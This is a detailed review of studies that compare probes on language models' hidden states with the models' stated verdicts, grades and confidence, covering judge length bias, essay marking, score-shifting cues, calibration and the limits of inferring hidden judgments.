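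Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time, so a probe could do well by learning that rule from the labels. To control for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before fitting the probe. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. On pairs balanced for length, a probe was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the verdicts.

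Length therefore explains much, but not all, of the original gap. Polish is harder to rule out, because nine features can't capture every way an answer may look impressive. The probe may still have learned that the more attractive answer is usually wrong on this benchmark. But it can't simply have reversed the judges' verdicts, because that would have been right only 54.4% of the time.

The gap was much smaller on most of the other benchmarks. In the table, "length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers, and the verdicts are averaged over both orders of the answers.

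| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Probe | Probe minus verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% | 22.3 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% | 39.0 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% | 6.4 |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 5.9 |
| Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 0.3 |
| PKU-Safe | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% | 3.9 |
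| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% | −2.7 |

Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading the hidden states when length alone predicts the label at least about 75% of the time. This rule selects datasets on which length is likely to mislead a judge, but also datasets on which a trained probe can exploit a quirk in the labels. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier beat the probe.

They also deleted one direction from the judges' hidden states, which eliminated the preference for longer answers but did not improve agreement with the human labels. The judges' errors therefore can't all come from a length preference that overrides an otherwise sound verdict.

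### Scoring one answer at a time

An expert grading scale usually applies to one text at a time, as in SummEval. On two sets of rubric scores from India, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that probes did no better than the judges' own scores. But each set had only 80 human scores, which may be too few to train a good probe. The fluency study had 1,280 summaries.

Girrbach and colleagues compared four kinds of score in a larger study. For pairs of answers, they counted how often the preferred answer got the higher score, breaking ties at random. For single answers, they calculated the correlation between the scores and human or GPT-4 ratings. The table gives averages over ten sets of pairs and seven sets of single ratings.

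| Score | Phi-4, pairs | Phi-4, single ratings | Qwen3 14B, pairs | Qwen3 14B, single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, 1 to 10 | 74% | 0.59 | 74% | 0.53 |
| Expected score | 80% | 0.59 | 64% | 0.29 |
| Probability of "yes" to "is this answer good?" | 76% | 0.52 | 78% | 0.46 |
| Probe | 80% | 0.46 | 78% | 0.48 |

On pairs, each model's probe only matched the best output-based method, and on single ratings it did worse than the written score. Girrbach and colleagues had trained the probes to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, which probably pushed the probes' scores towards the extremes and lowered the correlation. These probes were not trained on human ratings on a scale, whereas those for SummEval were.

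### Essay marks

Most probing work on human-marked student essays does not measure a reporting gap. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on essays about seven topics and tested them on an eighth. With Llama 2 7B, the probes' agreement with the human marks averaged 0.652 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that penalises large errors more than small ones. The best earlier trained system scored 0.597. But Chi and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and chose the one that did best on the test essays. They acknowledge that the higher score does not show that their method is better.

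In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) probed 25 models without instruction tuning on 75 responses from a Taiwanese English test. At the best layer, the probes explained an average of 77% of the variation in marks for full essays and 43% for short answers. The typical probe explained about a third less at the final layer. In 14 of 75 combinations of model and task, the final-layer probe did worse than predicting the average mark.

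This decline is consistent with information becoming harder to recover near the output. But each task had only 21 to 30 responses, and Huang and colleagues chose the best of 16 to 42 layers using those same responses. Choosing the highest of many noisy results exaggerates both the peak and the decline after it.

They also tested whether the models scored grammar, vocabulary and other criteria separately. Another model rewrote good essays to make them worse on one criterion, and the change in the hidden states gave a direction for that criterion. Steering with the direction for the damaged criterion had only about 2% more effect on the score than steering with the direction for a different one. Haldar and colleagues, however, found that different features tracked different criteria in SummEval. Both results can be true, because a model may represent criteria separately without using them separately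 when it scores.

### Cues that shift a score

Judges also react to information that should not affect the score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added such information to answers to 4,500 questions and had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. When Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by an average of 1.56 points. A note that 92% had found the answer helpful also lowered the score, by 0.46 points. A claim that the author had carefully revised the answer raised the score by 0.78 points.

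Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states with and without each cue to find the direction in which the cue moved them. Adding this direction to the hidden states of an unaltered answer biased the score, and subtracting it when the answer had the cue brought the score close to its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. A different cue's direction had less effect than the matching one but several times more than a random direction, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to score lower.

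The same directions predicted when a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. They reached an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks that Xu and colleagues had not used for training. A language model that saw only the text reached 0.63, but it had no training examples, so the comparison favours the hidden states.

Such a detector could identify scores that need checking. But the result also shows that hidden states carry the effects of irrelevant cues along with information about quality, so the same cues could bias a probe that predicts quality from those states.

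### Predicting another judge's score

A model may also be able to state useful ratings if researchers ask in the right format. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave a few solved examples to Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning. They then had it answer questions and predict how GPT-5.4 would score each answer from 0 to 9 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness.

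Agreement is defined as (1 − average error / 9)². The model scored 0.63 on one benchmark, which corresponds to an error of about 1.9 points. After training on 160 prompts, agreement rose to 0.73, an error of about 1.3 points. GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time before training and 88% afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was largely present before training, because the model did much better than random guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline. If GPT-5.4's scores typically differed from their average by 1.9 points, a model that always predicted the average would also get about 0.63. A model whose five most probable digits were always 5 to 9 could beat the 50% expected from picking five digits at random.

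The improvement from training is better supported, because it persisted when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored the answers instead. But all three judges were language models, so the trained model may have learned preferences that the judges share with each other but not with human experts.

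## Are probe readings better calibrated than stated confidence?

A model's fluency rating for a summary can differ from the experts' ratings simply because the model uses a stricter standard. This is less of a problem with probabilities, because researchers can compare them with how often the answers are right. In studies from 2026, probes were usually better calibrated than *stated confidence*, the probability a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. But most of these studies compared a probe trained on outcomes with stated confidence that hadn't been corrected. A simple correction can remove much of the probes' advantage, which remains clear mainly where stated confidence also ranks answers poorly.

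### A probe on a forecasting model

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. They asked it short-answer questions about news events, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing on a terrorism charge. Most prompts included five news articles. The model reasoned in writing, gave an answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. Another language model then checked each answer against what actually happened.

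The main test had 302 questions with ten forecasts each. The model was overconfident. In a separate run on nearly the same questions, its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of its answers were right. Almost all of the overconfidence was in forecasts above 50%. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. They tried all 36 layers, seven positions in the reasoning and three ways of combining the hidden states of many tokens. They compared the probes on the test questions and chose one that reads layer 21 near the end of the reasoning. Using the test questions to choose the probe may slightly inflate its results.

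The table also covers two GLM models that had no special training in forecasting, as well as questions from two other news sources. A dash means there is no figure for that comparison.

| Model and questions | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Eternis, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 | – | – |
| Eternis, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 | – | 0.587 |
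| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

On the main test, the probe halved the calibration error but separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain more information than it can express in words. The main test doesn't support this, because someone choosing which forecasts to trust would do equally well with either number. The probe had learned from thousands of known outcomes how often forecasts like these come true.

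The GLM results are better evidence of extra information, because those probes also ranked forecasts better. But some of the advantage may come from draft answers or probabilities in the reasoning that the probes read. When Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, the latter within the margin of error of zero.

They also tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning shows what influenced its forecast. They removed one news article at a time and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases, and Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector. But the stated probability already showed the change.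 Each figure was also an average of only three runs, so some of these shifts may be chance variation that affected both the probe and the stated probability.

### Correcting the stated numbers

The forecaster's errors were regular, so they are easy to correct without a probe. In an invented example, a forecaster uses only four levels of confidence. Someone with a record of 100 past forecasts at each level replaces that level with the share that came true, then applies the correction to 100 new forecasts at each level.

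| Stated confidence | Past forecasts that came true | Corrected confidence | New forecasts that came true | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 68% | 0.68 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 45% | 0.45 | 42% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 37% | 0.37 | 38% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 19% | 0.19 | 21% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The correction lowers the expected calibration error from about 0.13 to 0.02. It keeps the four levels in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.69.

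Researchers often fit a curve to the past cases. *Platt scaling* fits a logistic curve, and *isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never goes down. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted Platt scaling on half of a set of factual questions and reduced Llama 3.2 3B's calibration error on the other half from 0.568 to 0.008. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted curves sloped upwards for all 22 combinations of model and task, so the correction never changed the order of the cases.

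Sarfati and colleagues did not try this correction on the stated forecasts, so their main result doesn't show that a probe is needed to fix the forecaster's calibration. They tried it on mathematics, with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. On competition problems, corrected stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

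A correction works only if new cases resemble the old ones. For the original Qwen3-8B, Sarfati and colleagues corrected the token probabilities instead, but the calibration error on the competition problems was still 0.270, compared with 0.083 for the probe. Probes can have the same weakness. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that probes were far better calibrated than stated confidence on factual questions. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

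A correction also can't fix a poor ranking. On the Al Jazeera questions, the forecaster's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.587, so its high-confidence forecasts came true only slightly more often than its low-confidence ones. Suppose forecasts stated at 0.9 come true 40% of the time and those stated at 0.3 come true 33% of the time. Correcting them to 0.40 and 0.33 would make them calibrated, but would give a reader little help in choosing between forecasts. A probe that ranked these forecasts well would help, but Sarfati and colleagues don't report the probe's AUROC on these questions.

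The same limit applies to expert grades. A correction closed most of the gap for the fluency scores in Haldar and colleagues' study, but it could do little for the stated evidence grades in Tayebi Arasteh's study because those grades barely ranked the claims.

Ranking also matters when people use confidence to decide which answers to replace. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used confidence to choose between a model's answer and one from human raters, on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Measured against each dataset's reference answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. They tried raw and corrected confidence scores in 260 set-ups. Even the best rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the model alone and the raters alone.

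### Probes against corrected confidence

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared probes directly with corrected stated confidence. They asked three models to estimate, before answering each question, how likely they were to get it right, and corrected the estimates with isotonic regression. They trained linear probes on the same questions they used to fit the corrections. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for some of the 21 combinations of model and dataset.

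| Model and questions | Stated | Stated, corrected | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.097 |

The probe scored better than corrected confidence in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, worse in 8, and the same in one. The result depended strongly on the model. The probe scored better on all seven datasets for Olmo, five for Qwen3-8B, and none for gpt-oss-20b. One possible reason is that the models could reason before stating a number, while the probe used only the hidden states at the end of the question.

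Some of the improvement from correction required little information. Qwen3-8B answered only about 3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so a correction that always gave a low number would do well. On AIME, correction removed most of the error, but the Brier score was still more than twice the probe's.

In this study, the ideal confidence for a question is the model's own accuracy on it, measured as the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. If the model answers correctly in 60 of 100 attempts, the ideal confidence is 0.6, whichever answer it gives next. A probe that predicts this number well is estimating how reliable the model is on that question, but it may not be able to tell whether a particular answer is right.

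### When a model computes its confidence

If a model forms a good estimate of its accuracy and then distorts it when stating its confidence, researchers might be able to trace both steps inside the network. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence in that answer.

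Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's rating by editing its hidden state at the line break right after the answer. The request for a rating comes later in the prompt, so the hidden state there can't reflect it. Adding a high-confidence direction at the line break raised the rating, and adding a low-confidence direction lowered it. They also replaced the hidden state there with one from a different question. A high rating fell when the replacement came from a question with a low rating, and changed much less when it came from another question with a high rating.

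Kumaran and colleagues then blocked the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Blocking it from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings, though only with a short prompt. They conclude that the model assesses an answer as soon as it finishes writing it, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked. They think this is the main route but not the only one.

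Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the stated ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%, so the stored signal was not just a copy of those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of the answer, but the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Answers again counted as right if they matched the dataset's. The experiments explain where stated confidence comes from, but they don't show that the model has a better estimate that it fails to report.

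### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As ground truth, they used the model's accuracy over 50 attempts at each question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a linear probe correlated at 0.80 with this accuracy, even though the prompt asked only for a solution. They trained a second probe to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked only for a rating.

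The two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer (0 is a right angle). As in Tayebi Arasteh's study, this is weak evidence on its own, because random directions are nearly perpendicular too. A stronger test removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The remaining hidden state still explained 96–99% as much of the variation in stated confidence as before. So stated confidence seems to depend mostly on information other than the signals that best predict accuracy.

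The accuracy and confidence directions are not fully separate, though. Miao and Ungar also computed each direction by subtracting the average hidden state of low cases from that of high cases. With the prompt that asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26. Two random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional space would rarely have a cosine above 0.05.

When a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging confidence. However, the prompt told the model to give its rating before solving the problem, and Miao and Ungar read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The change must therefore come from the wording of the request.

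They then steered the models to make stated confidence match the probe's estimate. To find a confidence direction, they asked for confidence ratings on the same question under 11 sets of instructions, from extremely cautious to neutral, and compared the hidden states behind high and low ratings. They measured how much adding different amounts of this direction changed the average rating. For each new question, they used the probe to estimate the model's accuracy, then added the amount of the direction that should produce a matching rating. The final confidence was the average of 50 steered ratings.

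Steering the models to state the probe's estimates reduced the calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. But a program could display the probe's estimates directly, without steering the model. The comparison was also uneven, because Miao and Ungar corrected the probe's estimates with isotonic regression but left the models' original ratings uncorrected.

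### Solvable and unsolvable problems

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained separate probes for what they call knowledge and verbalization. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which either lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. The knowledge probe predicted whether the benchmark labeled the problem solvable. The verbalization probe predicted whether the model's response treated the problem as unsolvable, as judged by another language model.

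Across seven models, Xiros and colleagues' knowledge probes had AUROCs between 0.655 and 0.872, and their verbalization probes between 0.831 and 0.937. The two directions were partly aligned, with cosines from 0.255 to 0.647. This result may differ from Miao and Ungar's partly because Xiros and colleagues trained both probes on hidden states from the same responses, while Miao and Ungar's probes used different prompts.

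Xiros and colleagues also report that hints in the prompt affect a model's responses more than its knowledge. In Gemma 4 31B, a hint that the problem was probably unsolvable changed only the verbalization probe's prediction in 55.2% of cases and only the knowledge probe's in 8.4%. Much of this difference could come from training the probes on pooled responses to prompts with and without hints. A problem's solvability label is the same under every prompt, while the label for the model's response changes with the prompt, so training favours a knowledge probe whose predictions don't depend on the hints and a verbalization probe whose predictions do.

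Steering Qwen3-4B by adding the directions at every token made it reject up to 60–80% of the solvable problems, compared with about 1% without steering. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem avoided most of these false alarms, and the model still identified more of the unsolvable problems than it did without steering. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on how often the models called a problem unsolvable. A direction may therefore predict solvability even if the model does not use it when answering.

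### Stated, internal and behavioural confidence

Confidence can also be measured by how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared this measure with probes and stated confidence. They set out their hypotheses and tests in advance. The study covered five Qwen2.5 models and six sets of questions, with 500 questions for each of the 30 combinations.

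Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the internal signal (pooled rank correlation 0.086). But the probe was trained to predict whether the model's ten sampled answers to a question disagreed more than was typical for that combination, not whether an answer was right. A model can give the same wrong answer ten times, so even a perfect probe of this kind could assign high confidence to errors.

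The stated confidence was also unreliable. Scores from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with ratings in five verbal categories, and about 87% of the scores were 90 or higher. Such weak agreement between two versions of the same measure limits how closely stated confidence can agree with any other measure.

After Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the signals separately for each combination, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. Most of the increase came from differences in difficulty between the combinations. If a model gets most questions in one set right and few in another, calibration raises all the signals on the easier set and lowers them on the harder one. This makes the signals correlate when the sets are pooled, even if they give different predictions about which questions within a set the model will get wrong.

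To compare the calibrated signals, Ghosh and colleagues split the Brier score into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different confidence, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right overall. The table covers the 842 test questions that had all three signals. "Truth" means whether the model's answer was correct.

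| Calibrated signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. In nine of the ten combinations behind these figures, its calibrated value never rose above 0.5. It stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%, which kept the calibration error low but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probe distinguished them better, with a resolution about 60% higher. Agreement among sampled answers did better still and required no access to the hidden states, but it took about ten times as much computation.

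## Does a successful probe show that the model has made the judgment?

When a probe predicts the right answers better than the model gives them, researchers often conclude that the model knows more than it says. For example, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes picked the right option more often than the models did, and concludes that models encode knowledge they fail to use. A probe's accuracy on new cases supports only the claim that a classifier can predict the answer from the model's hidden states. Researchers who conclude that the model knows more than it says are also assuming that it has judged the case itself and that its stated answer leaves this judgment out.

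### From information to judgment

A hidden state can contain everything needed for a judgment that the model never makes. Suppose a prompt gives a patient's heart rate and systolic blood pressure, and the hidden state preserves both numbers. Doctors have flagged the patients whose heart rate is higher than their blood pressure, which can be a sign of shock. A linear probe trained on those flags will learn to subtract one number from the other, so it would identify the patients at risk even if the model had never compared the numbers.

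Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) and Belinkov (2022) for the point that a probe shows what can be decoded from hidden states, which may be more than the model uses. For example, in Kirin's own experiments, probes could predict whether a small model's answers to logic questions would be right. But pushing the hidden states along directions chosen in seven ways, several derived from probes, never consistently changed how often the model answered correctly, though the tests were small.

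There is also no general reason for a model to represent whether its answer is right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with refusal. Refusing is something the model does, so its hidden states must encode the decision somewhere. Correctness depends on the world, and the model can produce an answer without representing whether it is correct. In the same study, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best baseline that used features of the prompt. An expert grade likewise depends on things outside the model, namely trials, criteria and a panel's decisions, and a model can write fluently about a treatment without working out any of them.

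The last part of the argument, that the model fails to report its judgment, is also hard to establish from overall accuracy. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* describes a typical result in which a model is right 70% of the time and a probe on its hidden states 75%. This gap doesn't show that the model has hidden knowledge of about 5% of the answers, because the same totals could arise if the probe alone were right on 20% of the questions and the model alone on 15%. The probe and the model would then be two imperfect sources that often disagree, with the probe slightly more accurate. Researchers therefore need to report both the share of questions that only the probe gets right and the share that only the model gets right.

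### What the probe learns from its labels

Most comparisons in this field are between a trained classifier and an untrained report. Similarly, a doctor seeing a panel's four-level evidence scale for the first time would agree with the panel less often than a colleague who knows no more medicine but has read 1,000 claims with the panel's grades attached. The colleague would have learned that this panel rarely says "high", usually gives single trials "low", and is strict about certain outcomes. The difference in agreement would not suggest that the first doctor was concealing an opinion.

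A probe has the colleague's advantages, while the model usually gets only a one-line description of the scale. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) make a related point about probes for truth in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Researchers label statements by what people know, but the model may never have learned some of those facts. A probe trained on such labels can reflect the researchers' labelling choices instead of what the model represents as true.

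*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this uneven comparison. In three domains, the best probe outperformed the models' written confidence, and the paper suggests that hidden states encode confidence that the models don't fully express. But the probes were trained on labelled outcomes and could be chosen from any layer, advantages that the written confidence didn't have.

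Calibrating the model's output on the same labels as the probe can remove most of the difference between them. Shi and colleagues tested a confidence score based on entropy, which measures how undecided the output is. Its Brier score was 0.663, which by itself would make the output look nearly useless. After Platt scaling, it was 0.189, compared with 0.184 for a linear probe with the same correction.

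### Comparisons a claim should survive

A claim that the model has an unreported judgment should hold up in six comparisons, listed roughly from least to most demanding. The right-hand column gives the explanation researchers can rule out if the probe clearly does better.

| Comparison | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest label | The probe learned only how frequent each label is |
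| A classifier that sees only the text | The wording gives the label away |
| A probe on another model's hidden states | Any similar model that reads the case has the information |
| The model's own token probabilities, with a threshold or curve fitted to the same labels | The output contains the information, and a badly placed threshold hides it |
| A prompt with graded examples | The model misunderstood the scale or the answer format |
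| The same model fine-tuned to state the labels | The probe did better only because it had training |

Each comparison depends on the quality of its baseline. If a probe beats a weak text classifier, a stronger one might still find the label in the text, and prompting a model with eight examples is a poor comparison for a probe trained on thousands. Fine-tuning is the closest comparison, because the model learns from the same labels as the probe and still has to state its judgment. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* comes close to this test, reporting that models fine-tuned on their own probes' scores then stated calibrated confidence. But neither the probes nor the fine-tuned models detected wrong answers that a model gave consistently, and hidden knowledge would be most useful for those answers.

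A model may have made the judgment even if the probe fails a comparison. For instance, a word-count classifier beat all 22 probes on evidence grades, but a model could have formed the same judgment from the same words. The result only means that the probes' success is no longer evidence that the model made the judgment.

### Reading another model instead

If a probe detects a model's own judgment, it should work better on that model's hidden states than on another's. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with factual questions and mathematics problems. They recorded hidden states at the end of each question, before any answer, and trained probes to predict whether a particular model would get it right. To predict Llama's success, for example, one probe used Llama's own hidden states and others used those of Qwen or Gemma.

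On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over another model's for predicting whether it would answer correctly. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma could therefore predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's. To remove this shortcut, the researchers also scored the probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

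The table shows the AUROC of the own-model probe minus that of the best other-model probe, averaged over layers. TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

| Model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
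| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge about whether they will answer factual questions correctly, but not about whether they will solve mathematics problems. The factual advantage is consistent and grows in later layers, which fits the idea that each model remembers different facts, but it is very small. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 was 6.8% of the distance between the other-model probe's AUROC and a perfect score. That distance must have been about 0.5, so the other-model probe was at chance and Gemma's own probe reached only about 0.53. The same calculation puts the own-model probes between roughly 0.49 and 0.57 on all the factual disagreements.

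The disagreement test may also exaggerate the advantage. If a probe on Gemma has learned to detect whether Gemma will succeed, this improves its predictions of Llama's success when the two models agree and worsens them when they disagree. This effect could explain some of the gap, but it occurs only if hidden states contain something specific to each model, so the result still supports a small amount of private information.

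Most of the information these probes used was also available outside the model being probed. Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns, and found that these accounted for much of the probes' success on the factual questions. A question about an obscure person is hard for every model of similar size, and a probe can learn to recognise that without using any one model's assessment of its own answer.

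### What a good reader can find in the text

Kirin's study shows how much a probe's apparent success depends on the choice of text baseline. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions. Each question gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In cases where the model had not stated an answer in the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, the probe used the hidden states from those tokens to predict whether the eventual answer would be right.

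| Predictor of a right answer, first set of questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's token probabilities | 0.515 |
| Word-count classifier on the same text | 0.641 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to read the same text | 0.770 |

The hidden states seem to contain a good deal that the text doesn't show when they are compared with token probabilities or word counts, but not when they are compared with DeBERTa fine-tuned on the text. DeBERTa's result was fragile, though. The test had only 45 wrong answers, and DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last.

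Difficulty explains much of the signal too. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin combined the token probabilities with simple facts about each question, such as the number of steps in the proof. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states had 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, but the margin of error for the increase just included zero.

Kirin therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty. A word-count classifier did as well, at 75%. In most pairs, the wrong response reached its final answer sooner. In the remaining pairs, the probe did little better than chance. It may have been picking up early signs that the model was about to stop reasoning too soon.

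Similar clues appear in other studies. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer can predict correctness as well as difficulty can. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when models wrote their own answers.

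### Plausible falsehoods and invented cities

The statements used to train truth probes can make the task too easy. Azaria and Mitchell's false statements included claims like "zebras fly". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated their experiment and got almost the same result, an average accuracy of about 83% on unseen topics with Llama 2 7B. They then chose false statements whose wording the model assigned a fairly high probability. Accuracy fell to 74% for probes trained on the old statements and 77% for those trained on the new ones.

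Accuracy fell more when Servedio and colleagues used the model's own answers. They asked it each TriviaQA question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. Probes trained on these answers averaged 59% accuracy on questions from unseen quiz sites, where guessing would give about 50%. Adjusting the decision threshold didn't help.

This test is demanding because the model is unsure about every question and another language model supplied the labels. But it removes the clue that some questions are harder than others. It also covers the cases where a hidden judgment would be most valuable, since the model can produce the right answer but often doesn't.

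Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether truth probes respond to statements that have no known truth value. They wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They then took a standard truth probe, based on the difference between average hidden states, and gave it a way to reject statements unlike its training data. On word definitions with Qwen2.5 14B, the probe recognised only 7% of the invented statements as neither true nor false and labelled the rest true or false. This suggests that the probe was tracking something that merely correlates with truth.

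They propose that a valid truth probe should meet five criteria:

- **Correlation:** it predicts the labels of new statements.
- **Generalisation:** it works on other subjects.
- **Selectivity:** it doesn't call a statement true or false when it is neither.
- **Manipulation:** moving hidden states along its direction changes the model's output predictably.
- **Locality:** the change affects relevant words more than random ones.

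Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that chooses which tokens to read and has a separate class for statements that are neither true nor false. It did much better than the standard probe across 16 models. But its training data included invented names, and it often identified statements containing such names well even in early layers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that those layers respond to unfamiliar combinations of tokens, so the probe may partly be detecting strange words.

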